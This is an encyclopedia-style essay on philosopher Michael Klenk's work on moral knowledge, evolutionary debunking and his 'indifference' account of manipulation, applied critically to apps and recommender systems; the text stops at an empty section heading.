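# Michael Klenk on online manipulation and the ethics of persuasive AI

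## Early work on moral knowledge and moral change, from 2014

Michael Klenk is a philosopher who works on manipulation, autonomy and the ethics of artificial intelligence. He is best known for the view that manipulating people means influencing them without regard for whether the method shows them any reasons. According to his staff profile at the University of Technology Nuremberg, *Prof. Dr. Michael Klenk*, he did his doctorate at Utrecht University from 2014 to 2018, then joined Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) as a postdoctoral researcher. He held a fellowship at Stanford and St Gallen in 2019 and 2020, returned to Delft as an assistant professor, and has been Professor of Practical Philosophy in Nuremberg since 2026.

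Klenk's first subject was moral knowledge. An early TU Delft profile, *Dr. Michael Klenk*, places his research between metaethics (the study of what morality is), epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief) and moral psychology. Much of this work concerns what people should do with a moral belief once they learn where it came from.

### Evolution and the justification of moral beliefs

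Natural selection plausibly favoured ancestors who took a relative's interests as a reason to help, because helping relatives spread the genes they shared. The philosopher Sharon Street argued that selection shaped many basic moral beliefs in this way. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are true. Philosophers who make evolutionary debunking arguments conclude that the beliefs therefore lose their justification, at least if moral realism is correct. Moral realism is the view that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them.

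A debunker can challenge moral beliefs without showing that any of them is false. Evidence that a belief is false *rebuts* it, while evidence that it rests on a bad basis *undermines* it. Suppose you see wedges that look red on a factory conveyor belt, and the foreman tells you that a red lamp is shining on them. The wedges may still be red, but their looking red no longer gives you a reason to think so.

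Some realists answer with a "third factor" explanation, on which survival is good and evolution made people value it, so it is no coincidence that human values match the moral truth. In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk (2017) rejected Andrew Moon's version of this reply. He argued that it depends on externalism about defeat, roughly the view that facts outside a thinker's awareness can settle whether a belief loses its justification. Even if that view is granted, he argued, moral realism does not meet Moon's conditions.

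Another defence of realism had by then won a large following. It uses two properties that a belief can have:

- A belief is *sensitive* if you would not hold it if it were false.
- A belief is *safe* if you could not easily have gone wrong: your method would not have led you to a false belief on this matter or on any similar enough one.

*Modal security* is the principle that undermining information always gives you reason to doubt that your belief is sensitive or safe. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020), in *Modal Security*, propose it as a necessary condition on undermining, not a full analysis. In the factory case, you would think the wedges red under a red lamp whatever their colour, so the foreman's remark gives you reason to doubt that your belief is sensitive, as the principle requires.

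Klenk (2022), in *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, sets out the anti-debunkers' argument roughly as follows:

1. Information undermines a belief only if it gives reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe.
2. Evolutionary explanations give no reason to doubt that all moral beliefs are sensitive.
3. They give no reason to doubt that all moral beliefs are safe.
4. So they do not undermine all moral beliefs.

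The second premise can look like a trick because basic moral beliefs pass the sensitivity test automatically. Realists hold that the most basic moral truths, such as that survival is good as far as it goes, are true in every possible world. "If survival were not good" then describes something impossible, and on the standard reading any conditional that starts from an impossibility is true, including the one the sensitivity test requires. The debunkers' own account also supports the realist on safety. If evolution ran again from a slightly different start and produced creatures fairly similar to us, they would probably share our core moral beliefs.

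Klenk lets both premises stand. A debunker could insist on considering impossible worlds where survival is not good but people still believe it is, but that test would undermine too many ordinary beliefs. For example, people would still believe in tables even if atoms arranged like a table did not make a table. So he challenges the first premise.

He starts from a premise his opponents accept, that information which defeats a belief shows that the belief is not knowledge. He then defends the converse, that if you correctly learn that a justified belief of yours is not knowledge, you should give it up. He adds a theory from virtue epistemology that treats knowledge as an achievement. Hitting a bullseye is an achievement if the archer's skill put the arrow there, but not if a gust of wind did. Similarly, you know something only if your own cognitive ability contributed significantly to your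 getting it right. Modal security therefore fails if a belief can be sensitive and safe without being an achievement.

Klenk's example is a princess who believes everything in her green book because she loves green. Her father has the court mathematicians fill it with only mathematical truths. Similarly, suppose a boy doing multiplication homework always chooses the answer in blue because he likes blue, and his mother always prints the right answer in blue. His belief that seven times eight is fifty-six is sensitive, because it could not be false. It is also safe, because his method never gives him a wrong answer. Yet he does not know the answer, because he did not use arithmetical skill to find it.

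Debunkers think evolution plays the same role in our moral beliefs as the mother does in the homework. It ensures that people hold certain necessarily true beliefs, and their own ability deserves no credit for this. Someone who learned only this would learn that their moral beliefs are not knowledge, but would gain no new reason to think those beliefs insensitive or unsafe. Because modal security is a necessary condition, one such case is enough to refute it. Whether evolution does debunk morality depends on whether human ability really contributed so little, a question Klenk leaves for other work.

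The best reply is that the boy should keep his answer. Justin Clarke-Doane has suggested that information of this kind may lead people to give up the belief that they *know* something without giving up the belief itself. Klenk objects that they would then have to think "p, but I do not know whether p", which seems irrational. The homework case suggests that the reply is stronger than he allows. If the boy learns only that he chooses by colour, he should doubt his answer, but he should also doubt that his method is safe, as modal security predicts. If he learns about his mother too, his answer looks better supported than before. Klenk asks why safe and sensitive moral beliefs should count against our abilities instead of confirming them, but he does not answer the question. It does help him that the boy can check that his mother knows her tables, while nobody has an independent list of moral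 truths against which to check evolution, and debunkers grant only for the sake of argument that some moral beliefs are true.

### Evidence about one's own thinking

Debunking arguments offer one kind of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good your evidence is or how well you respond to it. In *Change in Moral View*, his introduction to a 2020 volume he edited, Klenk uses the example of someone who thinks eating meat is permissible. A friend describes how animals die in factory farms, which is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether eating meat is wrong. The friend then offers higher-order evidence by adding that the person holds this view only because they grew up among meat-eaters or because they enjoy steak.

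Only some facts about how you formed a belief are reasons to revise it. That you never looked at a good argument for the other side is plausibly such a reason, but that you formed the belief on a Tuesday is not. Klenk calls the task of telling these kinds of facts apart the classification problem, and he reads debunking arguments as attempts to solve it for evolution, culture or emotion.

Once a fact does count, the next problem is how to respond to it. Suppose Watson correctly infers from a bloody knife that the butler is guilty, but Holmes, the better detective, tells him that he reasoned badly. On the *conciliatory* view, Watson should become less confident, though a misleading remark can then lead him to give up a true belief. On the *steadfast* view, he should hold firm, which looks dogmatic. Thomas Kelly proposes weighing the knife and Holmes's remark together, at the risk of giving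 neither the weight it deserves. A *level-splitting* view lets Watson keep believing that the butler did it while accepting that his evidence may not support this, though it is odd to think both at once.

Klenk says that higher-order evidence should make some difference to moral views, because ignoring it is dogmatic and people can err even about necessary truths. He does not settle how much difference it should make, and he finds no existing answer fully satisfactory. The open question matters for his debunking paper, which relies on the claim that there is something irrational about holding a belief while denying that one knows it. A defender of level-splitting would want more argument for that claim.

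Others have been more definite. Kappel and Andersen argue in *Moral Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that a moral disagreement gives each side evidence that it has made a mistake, and that each should lower its confidence unless something defeats that evidence. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, a chapter in Klenk's volume, explore the view that other people's moral testimony can be a reason to revise a judgment you already have, but never a reason to form a new one.

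### What shifts judgments about sacrificial dilemmas

Experimental psychology supplies many candidates for such evidence. Klenk (2021) collected them in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, a systematic literature review and meta-analysis that grew out of his bachelor's thesis in psychology. He gathered the studies through a documented search and pooled their effect sizes.

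In a sacrificial dilemma, such as the well-known trolley problem, harming one person saves several. In the version called Switch, you can divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track with one. In Push, you can stop it only by shoving a large stranger off a footbridge. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. Researchers class the choice to sacrifice one person as utilitarian, because it serves the greater good, and the refusal as deontological, because it fits a rule against such harm. A situational factor is anything that doesn't change which choice counts as utilitarian or deontological and isn't a lasting trait of the person judging. Stress is a situational factor, but intelligence isn't, because it is a lasting trait.

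Klenk searched five databases in September 2018, found 915 records and ended with 53 articles containing 82 studies. He reports 36 factors that shifted judgments, although he gives the number as 32 in his methods section. The selection below shows how much the evidence behind them varies. The effect size *g* measures a shift in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Factor | Utilitarian judgments | *g* | Studies | Participants |
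|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in a foreign language | more | 0.39 | 9 | 2,033 |
| Good mood | more | 0.39 | 5 | 604 |
| Alcohol in the blood | more | 0.63 | 2 | 102 |
| Time pressure | fewer | 0.35 | 3 | 1,358 |
| Extra mental task | fewer | 0.34 | 6 | 1,218 |
| Order of the dilemmas | fewer | 0.45 | 5 | 1,042 |
| Harm by personal force | fewer | 1.27 | 4 | 663 |
| Serotonin | fewer | 1.79 | 1 | 24 |

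The pooled effect, counting shifts in either direction, was 0.36 after Klenk removed nine outliers. He takes the results as moderate support for Joshua Greene's dual process theory, which holds that fast emotional responses favour deontological judgments and slow, controlled thinking favours utilitarian ones. The effects of time pressure and extra mental tasks fit this theory well. Good mood fits less well because it is an emotional state but raises utilitarian judgments, and the theory doesn't obviously explain order effects. The support is also weaker than it appears from the pooled numbers, because Klenk mostly used the original researchers' labels for which kind of thinking each factor affects.

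There are other reasons for caution. Thirty-seven of the 53 articles reported an effect only in "personal" dilemmas like Push, not across dilemmas in general. A statistical test pointed to publication bias, and almost every reported effect was significant, so null results may have gone unpublished.

Klenk recommends that experimenters use standard dilemmas and report their full wording, since an apparent effect of serotonin might really come from how a question was phrased. He also notes that a rise in utilitarian answers could mean that people care more about the greater good, or just that they mind less about causing harm. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) suspect that these dilemmas are too unrealistic to tell us much about everyday moral judgment, a problem that standardizing them would not solve. Klenk partly agrees, citing an experiment with real consequences that did not reproduce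 the usual trolley results, but he would try to improve the method before abandoning it.

### Moral change

If passing moods and differences in wording change moral judgments, it is harder to see how people could improve their moral views by thinking better. Klenk and Sauer raise this problem in *Moral Judgement and Moral Progress*, where they argue that most theories of moral progress assume people have more control over their judgments than they do.

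Klenk also studied moral change in whole societies. He wrote on the "ethical turn" in anthropology, in which anthropologists made morality a subject of study in its own right. With O'Neill and other colleagues, he surveyed the literature on moral revolutions in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*. According to its abstract on the philosophy directory PhilPeople, there is little agreement on what makes a moral change a revolution, with some authors looking to its depth and others to its novelty or causes.

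In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (2022, published in a journal issue in 2025), Hopster, Arora and colleagues, including Klenk, ask what technology contributes to moral change. One of their cases is the end of duelling in Britain. Aristocrats had long fought with swords, which took years of training, but pistols replaced swords during the eighteenth century. Pistols were easier to get and needed less skill, so merchants and tradesmen could fight duels too. They describe this in terms of affordances, the actions an object makes likely for people with particular abilities and habits. Once the middle class took part, they suggest, duelling lost its value as a mark of aristocratic honour and eventually came to look ridiculous.

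Hopster and colleagues acknowledge that the history is open to dispute. The historian Robert Shoemaker, their source for much of the detail, rejects the idea that duelling declined because it spread to the middle class. In his London data, most duellists remained gentlemen, although the share of others rose. The case is better evidence that a weapon can change who takes part in a practice than that pistols helped to end duelling.

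### Kinds of influence and the turn to manipulation

To influence people is to change what they believe, feel or do. Rational persuasion does this by showing them reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of a belief, feeling or action. Coercion does it by force or threat, so that they have no acceptable alternative. Suppose a canteen manager wants staff to eat more salad. A talk about the health benefits would be rational persuasion, and a threat to sack anyone who buys chips would be coercion. The manager could also put the salad by the entrance, knowing that people tend to take what is nearest. That would be neither, because it gives nobody a reason to prefer salad and leaves everyone free to choose chips.

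Klenk discussed a cafeteria like this in *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI*, a 2024 interview with Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum. He described nudging, or steering people's choices through the setting in which they make them, as a form of manipulation, but said its good effects may justify it. His review of sacrificial dilemmas also mentions manipulation. At a referee's suggestion, he remarks that someone could use situational factors to sway public opinion on immigration, and that this would raise worries about manipulation.

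He does not trace his interest in manipulation to that research, however. He told Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum that it began with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm used Facebook data to target political campaigns. Manipulation on social media was widely reported in the news, but philosophers had hardly discussed it. Social media had also distracted him from his own work. In 2019 he won a fellowship on the ethics of social media, which he took to Stanford and St Gallen. He wanted to know what makes something manipulation, rather than simply join in blaming the platforms, and he found that nobody had a clear account of it.

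## Manipulation as careless influence, 2019 to 2022

### Manipulation and autonomy

At Stanford, Klenk wrote a short paper with the communication researcher Jeff Hancock. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), Klenk and Hancock criticised a common argument about online technology:

1. Online technologies influence their users.
2. This influence is manipulative.
3. Manipulative influence always undermines autonomy.
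4. So online technologies undermine their users' autonomy.

Klenk and Hancock discuss *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), in which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that people are autonomous if they can think about their choices and act on them, and if on reflection they endorse their own goals and reasons. Klenk and Hancock reject the premise that someone who is manipulated must lose autonomy, in the way that a bachelor must be unmarried. They think the link is more like the one between bottles and plastic, since a bottle doesn't have to be plastic even if most are.

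Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, whose creator wants to free users from convention. It reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped those goals, and prompts them to reconsider. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends because the friendships seem merely conventional, and starts training for a triathlon. She endorses these changes on reflection, so she meets the definition of autonomy, but Klenk and Hancock think the app manipulates her. They add that you can always ask how someone came to endorse their reasons, and then how they came to accept the grounds for that endorsement. Manipulation could enter at any step, and if autonomy required every step to be free of it, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

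Cordula's case is unconvincing. The app openly does what it is for, so Susser and colleagues could deny that it manipulates her, and readers who feel that it does may doubt that she is autonomous. Robert Noggle gives a better example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). A woman autonomously decides to leave an abusive partner, and when she is tempted to go back, a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend seems to support her autonomy, although one could reply that he undermines it temporarily to protect it later.

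Klenk and Hancock concluded that anyone who thinks online technology harms autonomy needs evidence, for example about which experiences lead users to feel their autonomy is compromised. They did not argue that the technology leaves autonomy intact.

### The hidden-influence view

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and could not easily notice it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision. Lying is one way to manipulate people, but playing on emotions or cognitive biases also counts if the target doesn't notice the strategy. They think it is plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, but not for a producer to print nutrition labels.

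The view explains why online influence worries people. Companies collect data that reveal individual weaknesses, and they can adjust what each user sees without the user noticing.

The main strength of the view that manipulation must be hidden is that it separates manipulation from coercion. People who threaten you or try to persuade you usually do it openly, whereas you discover manipulation afterwards, if at all. Klenk shows why this matters in *(Online) manipulation* (2021, in print 2022), with what he calls the demarcation dilemma. Suppose manipulation could be open. If the target sees the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If the target goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Either way, there seems to be nothing distinct left to call manipulation. The dilemma does not arise if manipulation must be hidden.

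### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk nevertheless thinks the view is false, because some manipulation is open. He borrows one example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York City, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that she will make her parents sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to. Janice feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that she would probably give in even if Mike admitted his motives.

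His own example is Zaire, an online marketer and expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had not planned to have children and had not thought much about it. She recognises that the advertisements are targeted, knows that the companies want her money, and does her best to ignore them. Even so, she begins to doubt whether she should stay childless.

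Zaire is the weaker example, since the advertisements might still work on her feelings in ways she doesn't notice. Klenk sees this possibility and adds other cases, including soldiers who lose trust in each other because of enemy propaganda that they recognise as a trick. Janice's case is harder to explain away. Noggle agrees in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people can hardly fail to notice guilt trips, nagging or peer pressure.

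Klenk also has a more general objection to the hidden-influence view, which implies that influence is not manipulation if the target notices it. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues will think of the car. On this view, if she sees what he is doing, he has not manipulated her. Klenk objects that whether an act is manipulation should depend on what the manipulator does, not on whether the target sees through it. He also thinks the view shifts the burden to victims. If they could have prevented the manipulation by noticing it, they may seem obliged to notice, and partly at fault when they don't. Governments might also find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators.

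This argument is less persuasive than the examples. "Deceive" works the same way, because a liar deceives people only if they believe the lie, but it doesn't follow that those who believe it are at fault. Susser and colleagues can say the same about manipulation. They already distinguish trying from succeeding, and would call someone manipulative for often trying to manipulate people, even if the targets notice.

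Defenders of the hidden-influence view could also say that *attempting* to hide the influence is enough, so the salesman would be a manipulator even if the buyer caught him. Klenk answers that some of the view's proponents, including Susser and colleagues, reject this version, and that this version weakens the link between manipulation and the actual growth of hidden influence online. Neither answer is strong. Susser and colleagues do say that manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it, but they also call attempted covertness "central to manipulation" and suspect that most open guilt trips are failed attempts at hidden ones. Attempts to hide influence may well have grown online too. The better answer is that Mike isn't trying to hide anything. Neither is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, an example Noggle uses against the idea that manipulators must hide their intentions.

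### Klenk's definition

If hiding is not what makes influence manipulative, something else must be. According to Klenk, a person acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
2. they disregard whether this method reveals to the target whatever reasons there are to do, think or feel it.

The first condition rules out accidents. A stranger whose coat makes you want one like it has not manipulated you.

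The second condition is about the method, not the goal. The canteen manager who puts the salad by the entrance may care a great deal about the staff's health, and the staff may have good reasons to eat salad. He still meets the condition if he chose the spot only because it works. Klenk says the same about parents who steer small children without trying to explain, though he suspects this is often permissible. He intends his definition to settle what manipulation is and to leave open when it is wrong.

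In the manuscript *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk explains that a method reveals reasons if it helps people act on the reasons they have because they recognise those reasons. The method need not be an argument, since pictures and displays of emotion can also do this. For example, a photograph of a diseased lung may help a smoker grasp how bad the disease is.

Klenk says that all his examples of open manipulation fit the definition, but he doesn't show how each one does. Zaire's advertisers fit if they chose the advertisements simply because they sell. Mike's case is less clear, because his fear is arguably a reason for Janice to reconsider, he tells her about it, and he believes that guilt is the right response. By the definition, he manipulates her only if he doesn't care whether making her feel guilty helps her see that reason. The story suggests that he doesn't care, but doesn't settle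 it. So two fathers could say the same words to their daughters, and only one of them would be manipulating.

### From "careless" to "indifferent"

Klenk later renamed his account the indifference view because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), "careless" too often suggested someone lazy or sloppy, while a typical manipulator plans with great care. His revised definition counts influence as manipulative if it is aimed at a goal and the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means.

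The two wordings are not equivalent. A con artist may work hard to keep his victim from seeing any reasons that bear on the deal, so he doesn't disregard whether his method reveals reasons. Taken literally, the second condition of 2021 excludes him. Klenk surely meant to include such cases, since he also describes manipulators as lacking the intention to reveal reasons. The later wording includes the con artist, though "indifferent" suits him no better than "careless". The later wording also doesn't require anyone to disregard anything, so Klenk can apply it to software that has no state of mind.

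*Interpersonal Manipulation* contains another version, in which manipulation is "negligent" influence. Here Klenk counts influence as manipulative unless the method actually reveals reasons and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it had not. Honest people who explain things badly would therefore be manipulators, such as a teacher who sincerely tries to show her class why a theorem is true but only confuses them. The wordings of 2021 and 2024 avoid this result because they depend only on why she chose her method.

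### Notifications in the Headspace app

The meditation app Headspace sends its users push messages called "Mindful Moments". For Klenk, these messages are manipulative if the designers want people to use the app more, no matter what, but not if they want to show users that there are reasons to meditate.

To test whether Headspace's messages are manipulative, one can ask whether the designers would have chosen them even if they had revealed no reasons for being mindful. By Klenk's definition, the messages are manipulative if the answer is "yes". The published article reverses this. Klenk writes that "no" indicates manipulation, but his explanation in brackets, that the designers wanted to maximise engagement for commercial reasons, only fits "yes". He does not say which answer is true of Headspace.

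Suppose a design team tests ten messages and keeps the one that gets the most people to open the app. That message might warn users that they are about to lose their streak or explain how a short break relieves stress. In both cases the team acts manipulatively, because it disregards whether the message reveals reasons. Users could not discover this from the message alone. They would need to know how the team chose it, for instance from records of what the team measured. Klenk thinks there are sound ways to establish this, but outsiders seldom have access to such records.

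### Sound arguments that win votes

A manipulative choice can therefore leave people with a good reason. The philosopher Moti Gorin had already argued for this in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014). Gorin holds that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it justifies anything, so they will use good reasons when those work best.

Gorin's main example is Candidate Green, who is running for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she made this the centre of her campaign. So she asks pollsters what voters care about, adopts the most popular policies on everything else whether or not she supports them, and argues for them persuasively. Gorin supposes that these policies are also the right ones. She wins, and then pushes through environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Her voters had good reasons to vote for her,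 but Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively.

Klenk retells this as a case about a politician who uses rational arguments only because they are the best way to win, and he agrees that she manipulates. His version leaves out the plan that Green played down, which her voters would probably resent most. Without it, the politician resembles a lawyer who argues well for a client because the client pays her, and it is less obvious that she manipulates anyone.

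The politician is also a counterexample to the test Klenk applies to Headspace. Suppose the voters respond only to arguments that reveal reasons. If her arguments had revealed none, they would not have worked, and she would have chosen something else. She therefore passes the test, although Klenk regards her as a manipulator.

Klenk can reply that she has no interest in revealing reasons for its own sake. He says in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators never pursue revealing reasons as a final end. But in the same manuscript, he describes a marketer who puts up a poster setting out the real benefits of a new medicine, and says she can avoid being manipulative without caring about the goals of everyone who passes. The marketer presumably wants to sell the medicine, so revealing reasons isn't her final end either. Either both women manipulate or neither does, depending on whether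 revealing reasons as a means to something else is enough to avoid manipulation.

A better test is whether they would stop giving reasons if something else worked better. The politician would, but an honest marketer would not. This test fits Klenk's description of a trickster who discovers that voters are rational and switches tactics. But it is harder to check, because it depends on what people would do in situations they may never have faced.

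### Selling, coercion and mixed motives

Klenk accepts that his definition makes very many economic exchanges manipulative, since sellers often don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them. He replies that manipulation need not be wrong. Others share this view, including Cohen (2025), who argues in a book-length theory that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle objects generally to neutral definitions of manipulation. People who call something manipulation usually mean to criticise it, and a definition that drops the criticism still leaves us asking which manipulation is wrong. By Klenk's definition, an applicant who wears a suit to an interview purely for effect would be a manipulator, though few people would object. Klenk suggests that manipulation is wrong when the norms of a situation call for persuasion instead. This would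 explain why parents should give their children more reasons as they grow up. He does not work out what those norms require of advertisers or app designers, who prompted much of the concern about manipulation. In 2024 he acknowledged that avoiding too broad a category remained a key challenge, at least for generative AI.

Coercion may also count as manipulation on Klenk's account, since a mugger chooses a gun because it works and need not care about revealing reasons. Klenk sees no problem with this, because coercion has further features, such as force, that distinguish it from other manipulation. But if those features are enough to identify coercion, critics of the hidden-influence view could have pointed to them from the start. For example, Mike's pressure on Janice is open and unwelcome, but he has not coerced her, because she can still go to New York. The demarcation dilemma is then much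 weaker, and so is the best argument for the hidden-influence view.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* distinguishes manipulation from coercion differently. Klenk says that coercers care a great deal about reasons, because a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply. Manipulators rely on reasons only some of the time. This distinction does not separate the mugger from the vote-seeking politician, since both give reasons only to get what they want.

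Mixed motives are a further difficulty because Klenk thinks that a person either manipulates or doesn't, even if some manipulation is worse than others. A charity might reject every appeal that does not honestly explain why its work matters, then pick whichever remaining appeal raises the most money. The aim of revealing reasons explains why the charity considered that appeal, but not why it chose it over the others. Klenk asks whether revealing reasons plays a "decisive role" in the choice. The charity seems to pass this test, because it would never have sent an appeal that revealed nothing. Yet a company could also pass by insisting on one informative sentence in an advertisement that otherwise relies on pressure. Klenk would need to say how much of a method the aim of revealing reasons has to explain.

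Noggle discusses Klenk's account only briefly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He groups it with attempts to define manipulation by the manipulator's state of mind, and suggests that it could be combined with an account of the influence itself. Marcia Baron makes a related proposal, which treats manipulativeness as a vice of going too far in influencing others. One of Noggle's objections to her proposal, that it may not be able to distinguish manipulation from coercion, is also relevant to Klenk's account. Klenk would reply that coercion can be a kind of manipulation.

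In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle defends his own theory that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. Voters who accept sound arguments for good policies make no obvious mistake, so on this theory it is hard to see how Klenk's politician manipulates them. Noggle and Klenk disagree about whether bad motives are enough for manipulation, or whether something must also go wrong in the target.

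Klenk considers the related objection that his definition ignores the target. He replies that the definition should focus on the perpetrator, and that the target's reaction should not decide whether someone has acted manipulatively. But he accepts that his definition covers only manipulative behaviour. A person can act manipulatively towards someone who takes no notice, so the effect of manipulation on its targets needs a separate account.

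## How technology without intentions can manipulate, 2020 to 2024

In 2021, Klenk defined manipulation as aiming to influence someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to that person. A recommender system, such as the software that picks what each user of a video site sees next, influences people. But it may have no aims, and it is odd to say that software disregards anything. If so, either only the people behind the system can manipulate its users, or manipulation does not require aims in the ordinary sense.

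### Software that pursues clicks

Klenk first argued that software without intentions can still count as having aims. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020), he borrowed a model from Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman, who treat the system and its user as players in a repeated game. The system makes a move, such as recommending a video. The user clicks or doesn't, which gives the system a reward and information about the user's preferences. The system then adjusts its next move. If the reward depends on clicks, the system behaves as if it wanted clicks, which Klenk thinks is enough for it to count as aiming at them.

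He then argued that a system that maximises engagement will show people whatever keeps them engaged, rather than aim to reveal reasons to them. It may still reveal reasons by accident. The nutrition app Cronometer, for example, emails customers that people who log an activity in their first week usually keep using the app. That may be a reason to log one, but if the app sends the email only because it works, Klenk counts it as manipulative. His argument holds only where engagement is the sole aim, and engineers could instead design a system to maximise engagement using only recommendations that come with an honest explanation.

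Klenk also argued that a system's influence on people may always be manipulative, whatever the system maximises. He doubted that software can grasp what reasons are, and a system that cannot grasp reasons cannot aim to reveal them. A system may learn that users aged 25 to 30 often like travelling, and predict that a trip will excite one of them. But people's reasons are not simply what they currently want, so nobody can infer them from behaviour.

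The premise still fits systems that only predict clicks, but in 2026 it is no longer plausible for software in general. Language models can explain why something a person wants would be bad for them, and can revise their advice in response to a better argument. Someone could still deny that these models understand reasons, but would need a different argument than that they only match traits like age with interests like travel.

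The argument was already flawed in 2020, because it used two standards for having an aim. Klenk says that a system has aims because it behaves as if it had them, but he denies that it can aim to reveal reasons because it doesn't really grasp them. If behaviour is enough, engineers could give a system this aim by rewarding it when users can afterwards state the best arguments on each side. But if a system must grasp what it aims at, it doesn't aim at clicks either, and so doesn't manipulate anyone. In a 2022 note, Klenk was no longer sure whether a lack of agency makes technology manipulative or means that the term doesn't apply to it. The argument about engagement avoids this problem, because a system that understood reasons perfectly could still ignore them when choosing what to show.

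Klenk thought manipulation by technology mattered for well-being. Manipulated people get fewer chances to assess their own reasons, which tends to reduce their autonomy. Some theories count autonomy as part of a good life. On theories that equate well-being with pleasure or satisfaction, the harm is indirect, and Klenk cited psychological research that links autonomy to happiness. He offered no evidence that recommender systems reduce their users' autonomy, although he and Hancock had asked for such evidence in 2019.

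### From intention to function

Many philosophers think manipulation must be intentional. In a survey of the field, Klenk and the philosopher Fleur Jongepier discuss an example from Marcia Baron, who points out that it would be strange to apologise by saying "I didn't realize I was manipulating you". It sounds less strange for a company to apologise by saying it didn't realise its software was manipulating people.

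Klenk came to think that intentions matter mainly because they rule out accidental influence, and that functions can rule it out too. The function of a feature is what it is there to do, whether or not anyone now intends it. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog, he uses YouTube's recommender system as his example. Saying that the system "wants" people to stay on the site is a metaphor, but it reflects the fact that the system optimises for engagement, so its influence is not accidental. He hopes this will give him a single account of influence by individuals, groups and automated systems.

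A "watch next" button can have a function that nobody intended. Suppose a designer adds the button to help viewers find the second half of a lecture. The site then runs automated tests and keeps any feature that makes visits longer. The button now mostly leads to unrelated clips, but it stays because it keeps people watching, even though perhaps nobody ever decided that it should. By Klenk's later wording, the button is manipulative because the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain why it is there.

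This verdict depends on which theory of functions is right. If a function is what the designer had in mind, the button's function is to help viewers. Klenk's appeal to what a system optimises for works best when engineers have written down a goal for it, which a button lacks. Functions are also very common. Babies' faces may have evolved partly to make adults care for them, but babies do not manipulate adults by having such faces. Klenk limits his proposal to social and technical functions, which excludes this case, but he would need to explain why biological functions are different.

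### How objects can be good or bad

Klenk had also moved away from designers' intentions in other work from 2020, on whether objects can embody moral values. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes reject the view, held by some philosophers, that technology is neutral and only its use is good or bad. They argue that an object embodies a value if it can contribute to that value because someone designed it to do so. A sea dyke embodies safety because engineers built it to protect people from floods. An ordinary kitchen knife may help people stay healthy, but it doesn't embody health, because nobody designed it for that.

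Klenk objects first that it is often impossible to tell what designers intended. They might choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. If another manufacturer copies the object exactly but for different reasons, two identical objects could embody different values. His second objection is that, on this view, the designer fixes an object's value permanently, although people find new uses for things, such as listening to religious sermons on portable cassette players.

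He proposes instead that an object embodies a value if it gives people an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. These abilities, called affordances, vary with the user. A chair, for example, lets someone sit only if they are a suitable size. An AK-47 rifle makes killing easy for a wide range of people, so it is bad even if nobody fires it.

To distinguish a rifle from a spoon, which can also kill someone given enough time, Klenk says we should ask how many people could kill with each object, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. But he admits that he cannot define "normal" without relying on practical interests, and people who disagree about a technology will often disagree about what counts as normal. For example, a video site's owners might regard an evening of watching as normal use, when that is what its critics object to.

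### The Philosophy of Online Manipulation

Klenk and Jongepier brought other philosophers into the debate in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), a collection of 20 chapters. In their *Introduction and overview of chapters*, they ask whether manipulation requires intentions, whether it can happen in the open, and whether it is always wrong or always threatens autonomy. The contributors disagree about intentions. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen think intentions are essential to understanding commercial websites. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt think that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement emerges from many people's actions, without anyone having to intend it.

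Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson ask what to do with the word "manipulation". People might talk as if machines manipulated them even if, strictly speaking, machines don't. Or people might ask what the concept is for and change it so that it applies to machines. Klenk's move to functions may be a change of this kind. If so, he only has to show that people would do better to use the word his way, not that they already use it that way.

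### Manipulated behaviour as the result of injustice

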